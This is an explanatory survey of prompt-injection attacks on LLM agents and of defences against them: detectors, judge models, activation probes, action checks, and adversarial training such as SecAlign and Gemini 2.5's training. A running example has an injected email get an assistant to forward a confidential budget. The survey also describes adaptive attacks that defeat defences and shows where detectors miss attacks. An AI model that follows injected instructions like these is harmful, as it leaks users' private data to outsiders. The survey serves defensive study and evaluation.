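# Prompt-injection defence: prevention, detection and continuous retraining

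## What prompt injection is, and what it means to prevent or detect it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker places instructions in content that the model processes, such as an email or a web page, to make the model do something its user or operator did not ask for. The developer and blogger Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). The problem became serious once developers gave models tools for sending mail, opening links and running code. Such software is usually called an agent.

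Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox. The assistant can also search the mailbox, open documents and send messages. One message is from a stranger and includes, amid ordinary business prose, a request that the assistant forward the draft budget to an outside address. The injection succeeds if the assistant sends the budget, and fails if the assistant only mentions the stranger's request in its summary.

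Real cases look much like this. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email was disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and was meant to get an employee's name and address submitted to an outside site. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails.

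### One text from several sources

To assemble the model's input, the application fetches the emails and joins them into one text with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, put this into notation. Write $s^t$ for the instruction of the task the user wants (the "target task"), $x^t$ for its data, $f$ for the model and $\oplus$ for joining strings end to end. Without an attack, the application returns $f(s^t \oplus x^t)$. The attacker cannot touch $s^t$ but can alter the data, replacing $x^t$ with

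$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e),$$

where $s^e$ is the injected instruction, $x^e$ is the data that goes with it, and $\mathcal{A}$ is whatever method the attacker uses to blend them into the original. In the email case $s^t$ is the request for a summary, $x^t$ the honest inbox, $s^e$ the instruction to forward, and $x^e$ the name of the document and the outside address. The attack succeeds when $f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x})$ accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. For agents that "instead" is too strict. An assistant can send off the budget and still deliver a perfectly good summary, and an attacker would prefer that it did.

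Nothing in $s^t \oplus \tilde{x}$ shows where the instruction ends and the data begins. Developers try to mark this boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. They train the model to give system text the most authority and tool output none. But the tags are also tokens (the word fragments the model processes) in the same stream, and they influence the model only because it was trained to use them.

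In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role tags affect the role a model assigns to each token. They trained simple classifiers to read that role from the model's internal activity, using identical web text wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When they tested the classifiers on a conversation about gardening, the passages of model reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as user text. In this test, the model assigned the role based on the style of the text, and the tags had almost no effect.

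One conversation is weak evidence, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and linked it to the success of attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. This is only a correlation. In a separate test, the researchers reworded attacks to keep the argument but remove the borrowed style, and the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is better evidence that the style helps attacks succeed.

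In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that Willison's analogy misleads people about the cure. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep a value separate from the command so that the database can never run it as one. A language model has no such separation to enforce. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", a deputy being a program that holds privileges and can end up using them for the wrong party. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, but this leaves open whether training can produce something close enough to a boundary for ordinary use.

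### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In the early cases, known as direct injection, the user was the attacker and typed instructions to hijack an application or make it reveal its system prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, in which an attacker with no access to the system plants instructions where the system is likely to retrieve them. The paper demonstrated the attack against Bing's chatbot and listed delivery routes including web pages, code repositories, text that a user copies and pastes, and email, for which the attacker needs only the victim's address.

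Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Liu and colleagues separate the two by task. A jailbreak gets the model to perform a request it would otherwise refuse as unsafe, while an injection swaps in another task, which may be harmless in itself. A filter for dangerous content would miss an injection that tells an email assistant to forward a document, because forwarding documents is part of the assistant's normal work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead separates the two by victim. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in an injection an outsider works against the user.

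People use the terms more loosely than either definition allows. Ho's article for Microsoft, *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, calls a jailbreak a "direct prompt attack" and the email case an indirect one. Willison objects to confusing the terms like this because developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking tend to dismiss it, since they don't much care if a model embarrasses its vendor. The confusion also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the same classifier often screens for both and a quoted success rate may refer to either.

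### The two-way division and its trouble

Defences are usually divided into prevention and detection, terms that come from Liu and colleagues, who tested five defences of each kind. A prevention-based defence changes the instructions or processes the data so that the application still completes the user's task when the data is hostile. For example, it might put delimiters around the emails or repeat the user's request after them. A detection-based defence checks whether the data contains an injection. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing such defences, still uses this division.

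Liu and colleagues acknowledged that detection has a limit, because someone still has to recover the clean data afterwards. If the assistant flags the inbox and stops, the budget is safe, but the employee has no summary, and a stranger has stopped the assistant from working with one email.

The larger difficulty is that "detection" describes a component's output (a verdict), while "prevention" describes what happens to the user's task. A detector that removes a hostile email before the model processes it, and lets the rest of the inbox through, does both. The meaning of "prevention" has also broadened. In 2023 it covered prompt wording and preprocessing, and fine-tuning a model as a defence was still a suggestion for future work. When *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field, the term also covered models trained to resist injection and security policies that specify which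 actions a model may perform.

Those last two have little in common. Suppose 60 in 100 hostile emails get the budget forwarded, and training cuts that to 2 in 100. An attack is now less likely to work, but the next one still might. Now suppose the mail software blocks any document in the finance folder from being sent outside the company. This rule stops every attempt, however persuasive the email, provided that it covers the case and the code has no bug. A comparison of "prevention" with "detection" that averages these two defences is of little use to a buyer.

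Microsoft (2025) has a more useful scheme, which divides its own measures into prevention, detection and mitigation of impact, and classifies each as probabilistic or deterministic. This separates the question of when a defence acts during a run from whether its behaviour comes from training and prompting or from a fixed rule. Detectors and model hardening (training the model itself to ignore instructions in untrusted data) are nearly always learned defences, while permissions, data-flow policies and required confirmations are deterministic controls. Microsoft considers deterministic detection of injections an unsolved research problem.

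### Following the forwarded budget

A detector can score each email before the model reads it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is one such classifier, trained on known injection techniques in several languages, and the application decides whether to drop a flagged message or halt. Spotlighting, another Microsoft technique, marks the untrusted text at this stage, for instance by putting a special character between all the words, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey marked text. The marking is mechanical, but whether it helps depends on the model. A fixed rule can also apply at this stage. For example, if the assistant has no permission to open the budget, it can't carry out the stranger's request.

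**Inside the model.** If the email gets through, a hardened model should treat the request in it as more text to summarise. Some detectors also operate at this stage. Zou and colleagues' detector applies a simple linear classifier to a model's internal activity as it processes the text, which requires only one pass through the model and no generated answer.

**Before an action runs.** Once the model has been fooled, it issues a command to send the budget. That command is only text until ordinary software executes it, and the software can refuse. OpenAI says an attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. Here the source is the stranger's email and the sink is the send function. ChatGPT checks for outgoing transmissions of information from a conversation, and either shows the user what would be sent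 and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission. In Outlook, Microsoft's assistant drafts messages and the user must send them.

Confirmations are an awkward case because the software guarantees that the question appears, but a tired employee can click yes without checking. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to review the details before they confirm, which suggests that the control is weak when they don't.

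**After the event.** Once the budget document has gone, the remaining task is to find out how. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. He expects attackers to need several tries, so a run of failed calls may expose one who has not yet succeeded. Zou and colleagues also describe attribution methods, which trace an output back to the passage that caused it. Logging and attribution cannot recover the document, but they can supply examples for the next round of training.

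### How to read the numbers

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts that make the system carry out the attacker's goal, so 50 successes in 100 runs is 50%. What counts as success varies a good deal. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that closely matches the running example. A simulated user asked for a summary of recent emails (or, at the harder levels, put a question to the mailbox), one of the emails came from a contestant, and the assistant had a tool for sending mail. The 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct attack emails. About 29,000 of these (14%) triggered the forbidden call, but only about 3,000 (1.4%) also got past whichever defence was in place. A low rate can also mislead, because attackers can try again. At 1% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

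The *false positive rate* is the share of benign items that a detector flags. Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated their detectors to keep this rate below 5%. At 5%, a detector would flag ten emails in an inbox of 200 harmless ones. The *false negative rate* is the share of attacks that a detector misses.

A *threshold* is the score above which a detector flags an item. An email that scores 0.7 is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 and passes at 0.8. Liu and colleagues tested a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model, and set its threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of a sample of clean texts. It then missed between 77% and 100% of attacks, depending on the task. They also tried asking GPT-4 whether a text was safe to pass on. This method missed no attacks but flagged between 15% and 93% of the clean texts. Reporting only one of the two error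 rates could make either method look excellent, so readers need both.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. Zou and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a competitor to their own detector, on clean text. It wrongly flagged at most 1% of the items in four collections of short texts, but every item in two collections of long ones.

An attacker writes a *static attack* before knowing the defence, and revises an *adaptive attack* against the defence until it works. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and another defence that relies on prompt wording. Static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When an automated search revised the attacks, the success rate rose above 95% against both defences.

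### Three positions

Some developers rely mainly on detectors and keep retraining them. New attacks keep appearing, and a developer can update a separate classifier without changing the main model. Microsoft says it continually updates Prompt Shields for this reason.

Others prefer to train the model to resist attacks, so that fewer are left to detect. OpenAI reports that most attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. OpenAI is describing its own product, however, and does not give a rate.

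The remaining position is that a system should stay safe even when an injection succeeds, which requires controls outside the model. David C argues for this, as does Willison, who calls catching 95% of attacks "a failing grade" in web security. Willison advises users never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way of sending data out, all of which the email assistant has.

Microsoft and OpenAI use all of these measures at once, so the dispute is over which of them a system can rely on. It is partly about whether a detector or a hardened model would stop a request for the budget phrased in a new way, and whether it would still do so on the stranger's fiftieth revision. Retraining closes gaps, but only after an exposure window, the time between the first use of a new attack and the release of a defence that stops it. It also has drawbacks, including over-defence, where a detector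 flags a harmless newsletter about prompt injection because it resembles an attack. Defences also fail in different ways. If a detector misses a malicious email, the company's budget may leak, while a rule that forbids outside forwarding will eventually stop the employee from sending that budget to the auditor.

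## The case for detectors that are kept up to date

A company that already runs the email assistant could add a detector without changing the model. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) count this as a main advantage of their detector over defences that require retraining the model or redesigning the system around it. Many companies can't retrain their model because they rent it from a vendor.

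Whoever runs a separate detector can update it separately. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes a set of open-source detectors that Meta uses in production. A developer who can write a text-matching pattern or a prompt can add a scanner to the set. The paper compares the set to Snort and YARA, older security tools whose users share rules for recognising network attacks and malicious files. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor are broadly similar products.

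The operator can also tune a detector to the application. A finance department might tolerate more false alarms than a sales team that gets hundreds of messages from strangers. Operators can tune most detectors by moving the threshold, and with PromptArmor they can also rewrite the prompt, for instance to make it stricter or focus it on one type of attack.

Detectors also record what they flag, which is useful even when they aren't set to block anything. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes prompt-shield, an open-source detector that keeps a running tally of near misses from each source. In a test, ten messages that scored below the threshold caused it to block a later message from the same source that would otherwise have passed. The stranger who keeps rewriting the request for the budget might trip this tally, but not if they change address each time.

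### The comparison with spam filters

Email is usable even though spam filters let some spam through. A spammer writes to millions of people because a few will buy something. If a filter stops 99% of the messages, the spammer's income falls by about 99%, and many campaigns stop being worth the trouble. Similarly, if an attacker plants one injected instruction on thousands of web pages to see which assistants obey it, the attack may not be worth the trouble if most attempts fail. Once somebody has spotted one copy, an update to the detector can protect everyone who hasn't encountered it yet.

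The spam analogy works less well for the forwarded budget. A missed spam message wastes a few seconds of the employee's time, but a missed injection could leak a confidential document. An attacker who wants that document doesn't care whether other attacks fail. Spam filters also get corrections from users, who report the spam that slipped through, whereas the employee here may see a normal summary and have nothing to report. So the spam argument seems right for mass attacks on systems where a single failure does little harm, but it gives little reassurance about a targeted attack on something valuable.

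Chennabasappa and colleagues see no deterministic solution to the risks that agents face, so they want a monitor as a last layer of defence. On that view, a detector that catches most attacks is worth having because fewer would be caught without it. Advocates of controls outside the model reject the premise that no deterministic solution exists.

### Small text classifiers

The detectors that need the least computing power are small language models fine-tuned to classify text as benign or as an attack. Meta's PromptGuard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), small enough to run without specialised hardware. The security company Protect AI has released a similar detector, and PIGuard is an academic example.

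Before leading the work on PIGuard, Li and Liu (2024) built a forerunner, *InjecGuard*, and published its training data and method, which most vendors don't do. They collected 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections, nearly all from 20 public datasets. Injections in some formats, such as spreadsheet files, were rare, so they had a language model write a few hundred more in 17 formats, including email. They then trained a standard small model to label texts of up to 512 tokens.

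This first version had learned to treat certain words as signs of an attack. To find them, Li and Liu gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged, since no single token can be an attack. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. Adding the extra formats, an update aimed at one weakness, had made another worse by lowering accuracy from 75% to 64% on NotInject, their set of 339 harmless sentences that include words common in attacks. The retraining raised it to 87%.

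A classifier of this kind receives only one piece of text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for such detectors, describes a component that keeps no record of earlier requests and gets no information about what the model did next. The classifier's input doesn't include what the employee asked for or the fact that the assistant can send mail.

That is a problem with the stranger's email, which only asks for a document to be forwarded and contains no odd formatting or demand to disregard earlier instructions. PromptGuard 2 would probably let it through. Meta's first version was meant to catch attacks like this one, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the user's intent. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore narrowed the second version to explicit techniques, such as phrases that cancel earlier instructions or text that imitates the system's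 own formatting. InjecGuard may be more likely to catch the email, since its training data included injections in emails, but it too can use only the wording.

### A second language model as judge

PromptArmor prompts a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4.1, to check whether the data contains an injected instruction and, if so, to quote it. Ordinary code then searches the original text for the quoted words, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation. It deletes any match and passes on the rest. The employee would still get a summary of the stranger's email, without the request about the budget.

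The judge can take the user's task into account, so it should be able to flag a request to send a document when the user asked only for a summary. But it has no access to the agent's later actions, and it is itself a language model processing hostile text, so an injection could fool it too. Shi and colleagues have a decent answer to the second problem. Attacks succeeded 55% of the time against undefended agents running on GPT-4.1, but the same model caught nearly all of them when it had to inspect the text instead of acting on it.

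Weaker judges did much worse. GPT-3.5 could not explain what "prompt injection" meant, and it missed 60% of attacks. After the researchers added a definition to its prompt, it missed 16%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. A model with 600 million parameters flagged 63% of clean texts. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it missed 76% of attacks instead. Newer and larger models had low rates of both errors. Shi and colleagues conclude that PromptArmor will keep improving as general-purpose models do, with no further work on the detector.

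### Linear probes on the model's activations

PIShield, the detector from Zou and colleagues, turns a model's internal activity into a score with a single formula:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is a list of numbers, typically thousands, that represents the text at one layer of the model. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, writes it as $h_l = \mathrm{LLM}_l(x)$, the activation at layer $l$ for the last token of text $x$. The last token is convenient to use because the model has by then combined information from everything before it. The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. A standard function, $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, converts the score into a probability, so a threshold of 0.5 flags every text with a score above zero.

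To find $w$ and $b$, Zou and colleagues ran 10,000 clean passages and 10,000 with an inserted instruction through an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without changing the language model, they fitted a classifier at every layer on 80% of the data and kept the layer that did best on the rest. When they tried a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions, no layer's classifier worked well. This supports their explanation that the classifier picks up the model's own encoding of "this text contains an instruction".

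The stranger's email contains an instruction, so the probe should flag it, but it would probably also flag a colleague's message asking for the slides by Friday. PIShield examines the email without the user's request and cannot distinguish a hostile instruction from an ordinary one. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions in the data can cause false positives. Their clean test sets came from question answering and other standard language tasks, so their low false positive rate may not hold for an inbox, where ordinary requests are common.

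Probes also need access to activations, which a company that uses its model through an API usually lacks. It can run a smaller open model on the same email and probe that one, but $h$ then comes from the smaller model, which may represent the email differently from the assistant's model.

### Tests with a hidden answer

A different kind of detector tests a suspect email on a separate language model that has no access to anything valuable. The tester tells this model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows, which is the email. If the model repeats the key, the email counts as clean. Otherwise, something in the email has presumably diverted the model.

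Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, a team that overlaps with the one behind the 2023 benchmark, improved this test by making the separate model worse at resisting injection. A gullible model follows injected instructions more readily and so loses the key more often. Write $g$ for this model, $s^d$ for the instruction to repeat the key, and $k$ for the key. DataSentinel flags a text $x$ when

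$$k \notin g(s^d \oplus x).$$

They trained $g$ as a game against a simulated attacker. For one attacked text $\tilde{x}$ and one clean text $x^t$, the objective is

$$\min_g \Big[ \max_{\tilde{x}} \big( -\ell(k, g(s^d \oplus \tilde{x})) - \alpha\, \ell(y^e, f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x})) \big) + \beta\, \ell(k, g(s^d \oplus x^t)) \Big],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that shrinks as a model's output gets closer to the given text, $y^e$ is the output that the attacker wants from the application's model $f$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The attacker picks $\tilde{x}$ so that $g$ still repeats the key and $f$ still carries out the injected task. The trainer then adjusts $g$ so that the key disappears on attacked text, while the last term keeps it in place on clean text. The two steps alternate for a fixed number of rounds, with averages over many texts in place of single ones.

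With the stranger's email, $g$ would probably start responding to the request about the budget and drop the key. As with the probe, a colleague's genuine request might have the same effect. The DataSentinel paper acknowledges that the test is weaker when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. If the email contained no request, only wording chosen to make the summary report that the auditors have approved the budget, $g$ would have no other instruction to follow instead of repeating the key, and DataSentinel may well classify the email as clean.

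### Checks on the proposed action

Meta's AlignmentCheck examines what the agent is about to do, rather than the email. After each step, a large language model receives the user's request, the agent's reasoning and actions so far, and the action the agent has just selected. The model judges whether that action serves the request. In one logged run, a user asked for feedback on two websites. The agent went to a third that the user never mentioned, and AlignmentCheck flagged the visit.

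This approach suits the running example best. The employee asked for a summary and the assistant is about to send a budget to an outside address, so the mismatch is obvious, however polite the stranger's message. It would be less obvious if the employee had asked the assistant to deal with any messages that needed a reply. The judging model is prompted to treat doubtful actions as acceptable, which reduces false alarms but makes it easier for an attacker to succeed by asking for something that resembles the task. A misleading summary would probably also pass, because the employee asked for a summary.

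AlignmentCheck does not receive the emails and web pages themselves, so it is harder for attackers to give its judging model instructions directly. Chennabasappa and colleagues still list prompt injection of that model as a risk, and they describe AlignmentCheck as experimental.

### What the developers report

The figures below are the developers' own, apart from the times for PromptArmor and DataSentinel, which come from a comparison by Zou and colleagues.

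| Detector | Developers' test | Clean items flagged | Attacks missed | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, 86M (Chennabasappa and colleagues) | Private set of English jailbreaks | 1% (fixed in advance) | 2.5% | 92 ms |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu) | Three existing benchmarks | 14% | 23% | 15 ms |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 (Shi and colleagues) | AgentDojo | 0.56% | 0.13% | 1,044 ms |
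| PIShield (Zou and colleagues) | Six clean and eight hostile collections | 0.5% | 1.4% | 33 ms |
| DataSentinel (Liu and colleagues) | Seven language tasks | About 0% | At most 7% | 753 ms |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick (Chennabasappa and colleagues) | Meta's own goal-hijacking test | 2.5% | About 17% | 860 and 1,490 ms in one logged run |

The table omits Protect AI's detector because, according to Shire and Kim, its published figures come from a private test set that outsiders can't check. Li and Liu tested the detector's second version and found that it caught 49% of attacks and flagged 14% of ordinary benign texts, taking 16 ms per text.

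The rows don't form a ranking. PromptGuard 2 faced explicit jailbreak techniques, which are the attacks it targets, so we can infer little from its 2.5% about how it would handle a polite request for a budget. AgentDojo is closer to the running example, with simulated agents for banking, travel, workplace chat and office tasks, but Shi and colleagues used only four styles of attack. They also ran DataSentinel on AgentDojo, where it missed 49% of attacks, far more than in its developers' tests.

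The comparison between old and new detectors also depends on the measure. Meta compared its two PromptGuard generations on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text. On English text, the old model scored 0.987 and the larger new model 0.98. But at a threshold that flags 1% of benign texts, the old model caught 21% of attacks and the new one 97.5%. This gap doesn't show up in AUC, which averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would tolerate.

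Chennabasappa and colleagues also tested their detectors on whole agents by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models under a single style of attack. Without a detector, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time and the agents completed 47.7% of their tasks. PromptGuard 2 reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% with almost no loss of completed tasks. AlignmentCheck reduced it to 2.9%. The two together reduced it to 1.75%, but the agents then completed only 42.7% of their tasks. Chennabasappa and colleagues call this drop modest, but a company might disagree, because it means losing about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed.

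A detector's speed limits where it is practical to use. Checking 50 emails one after another would take InjecGuard less than a second and PromptArmor nearly a minute. Timings vary with hardware and text length (Meta reports 92 ms for the first PromptGuard, Li and Liu 15 ms), but this variation is too small to explain the gap between small classifiers and large judges. The gap is also a good reason to combine the two, as LlamaFirewall does by running a fast classifier on all input and a slower check on the agent's actions.

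### The claim about updates

None of these results tests whether regular updates keep a detector effective, because each describes a detector at one moment. They do show that different types of detector need different kinds of update. An operator can change PromptArmor quickly by editing its prompt or switching to a newer model. A probe needs new examples and a refit of $w$ and $b$, while a small classifier needs retraining. Munirathinam's package includes a shared feed of signed threat data, so that threats found at one installation can help improve detection at others.

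The move from PromptGuard 1 to PromptGuard 2 comes closest here to showing that updating works. Meta trained the second version partly on attacks from its repeated testing of earlier versions, and detection at a 1% false positive rate rose more than fourfold on data from outside the training sets. But Meta also changed the training method and stopped trying to detect the broader kind of hijacking, so some of the gain may come from the narrower task. Some detectors improve along with general-purpose models, but attackers can use the better models too.

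This position holds only if defenders keep the exposure window short and each update stops reworded versions of an attack as well as the original, without raising false alarms so much that people switch the detector off. Defenders also have to keep doing this faster than attackers can find the next attack that works.

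## The case for training the model to ignore injected instructions

Any injection that gets past a detector reaches an email assistant that still can't distinguish the employee's request from the stranger's. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (not the team behind PromptArmor) make this objection to external filters in general. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), they argue that filters can be brittle, that new attacks get round them, and that filters leave the root cause in place, because the model still confuses trusted instructions with untrusted data. On this view, the model itself should be trained to distinguish the two, whatever other defences surround it.

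The model also has more information than most detectors. It receives the employee's request, the emails and the list of tools, and it picks the next action. A model that had learned to distinguish the employee's instructions from injected ones could also finish the task. It would note that a stranger asked for the draft budget and move on to the next message.

### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to operating systems. An operating system normally restricts what each program may do, and only its core runs in "kernel mode", with access to everything. Language models at the time treated every instruction as though it ran in kernel mode, even one from a stranger's email. The paper proposes ranking instructions by privilege, so that the model follows the higher-ranked one when two conflict.

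The original method had three levels. The researchers generated conversations in which instructions from different levels conflict, and trained GPT-3.5 on them, first by having it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then by rewarding the kind of answer that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In a conversation with the email assistant, for example, the user might ask for a summary, a tool result might contain the request for the budget, and the right answer would be a plain summary.

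"Conflict" needs a broad reading here, because the assistant could both write the summary and send the budget. The model has to learn that instructions in a tool result have no authority, even when they request something the user never ruled out. Unlike an operating system's privilege levels, which the processor enforces, this rule depends only on the model's training.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

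StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published in 2024, tries to make a model treat instructions and data separately, much as a database does with parameterised queries. The application puts its instruction in one part of the input and the data in another, with reserved tokens marking the boundary. A filter deletes those tokens from untrusted data, so an attacker can't fake a boundary in an email. The developer then fine-tunes the model on inputs with injections in the data part, each paired with the answer to the genuine instruction.

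The filter is ordinary code, but whether the model respects the boundary still depends on training. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that StruQ's training brought the success rate of hand-written attacks close to zero, so its markers probably influence the model more than the role tags that Ye and colleagues tested. The training was less effective against unfamiliar attacks, particularly those optimised by automated search.

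### Pairs of correct and hijacked answers

*SecAlign* (2024), partly by the same researchers, kept StruQ's delimiters and filter but changed the training. Each training example has an input $x$ that contains an injection, a desired answer $y_w$ that responds to the user, and an undesired answer $y_l$ that responds to the injection. In the running example, $x$ is the inbox containing the stranger's email, $y_w$ is the summary, and $y_l$ is the command that sends the budget.

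The model learns to prefer $y_w$ through a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The function $\sigma$ is the same one that turned PIShield's score into a probability. A larger value of the constant $\beta$ makes the loss flatten out sooner, so the model strays less from the frozen copy.

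At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms equal 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the summary twice as likely and the hijacked answer a tenth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression in brackets becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 10)$, about 0.30, and the loss falls to about 0.55. Supervised fine-tuning on the same example would reward the model only for making the summary more likely, whereas DPO also rewards it for making the hijacked answer less likely.

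DPO normally needs people to say which of two answers they prefer. SecAlign doesn't, because the preferred answer is always the one that responds to the user rather than to the injected instruction. The researchers could therefore build their examples automatically from existing instruction data. *May I have your Attention?* reports that both hand-written and optimised attacks had near-zero success rates against SecAlign, but it then describes attacks designed around the models' architecture that broke both StruQ and SecAlign. An improved version of SecAlign became Meta SecAlign, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers call it more robust than existing industry solutions, especially for agents.

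The automatic rule suits an assistant that only summarises. It works less well when the employee says "deal with anything that needs a reply", because the employee then wants the assistant to act on some of the requests in the inbox, and a model that had learned to ignore them all would be no use.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the ranking more finely, into five levels, and uses a version of this loss in which serious violations count for more. For example, a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules is a worse failure than a conflict near the bottom of the ranking. Five levels can conflict in ten pairings, and the paper found no earlier published method that had tested all ten.

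### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5

Most of these methods began as research on modest models. Shi, Lin and colleagues describe a three-step process that a developer used on a commercial model.

They began with a large set of realistic conversations between a user and Gemini. The conversations varied in the tools Gemini could call (such as email retrieval, document summaries and calendar access), what the user had discussed earlier, and the private information an attacker might want, such as a passport number.

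Next, the researchers used three search programs to revise injections automatically until they fooled Gemini. TAP and Actor-Critic wrote in ordinary language, while Beam Search used random tokens. The researchers gave the successful injections to another model as examples, and it wrote thousands more in different styles and settings. They kept the ones that fooled Gemini.

The researchers then needed a correct response to each successful attack for Gemini to learn from. They ran each attack again, adding a warning after the retrieved data not to reveal private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A separate model without access to the untrusted data then compared each response with the user's request and discarded any that still followed the injection. This filter is much like AlignmentCheck, so a detector helped to produce the training data, although advocates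 of this defence think detectors aren't enough on their own. Because the responses came from Gemini itself, fine-tuning on them was less likely to damage its other abilities. The researchers combined this supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which didn't need the corrected responses.

They also kept some tools out of training. The training data included the email functions but not the calendar functions, so a test on the calendar shows whether the training carried over to an unfamiliar tool. The test also used different conversations and private details, but the same attack programs.

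### Gemini 2.0 against Gemini 2.5

In the main test, a user's passport number appeared early in the conversation, and the user later asked for a summary of an email or calendar event that contained an injection. The attack succeeded only if Gemini called the right function with the real passport number. The researchers took the best injection each attack program had found and tried it on conversations the program hadn't used. A success rate of 50% therefore means that one fixed text worked in half of those conversations.

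| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which on the figures above is a fall of 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Most of the fall comes from Beam Search, which nearly stopped working. The two attacks in ordinary language fell from 91% to 62% on average, and TAP on the calendar hardly changed. That last result counts against the training because it combines the strongest attack with the unfamiliar tool. The stranger's polite email is also more like TAP's output than like random tokens.

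The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training either, since Gemini 2.5 was a more capable model in other ways. Across successive versions of Gemini, Shi and colleagues sometimes found that a model better at following instructions was also easier to attack, and they suspect this is why the attacks in ordinary language declined less.

Shi and colleagues also ran an easier test. They took 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that weren't in the training data. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0, but succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. They say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

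They report that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. This is evidence that adversarial training didn't seriously reduce the model's usefulness, but weaker evidence that it didn't reduce it slightly. Testing for a slight reduction would require a comparison with the same model without the adversarial training.

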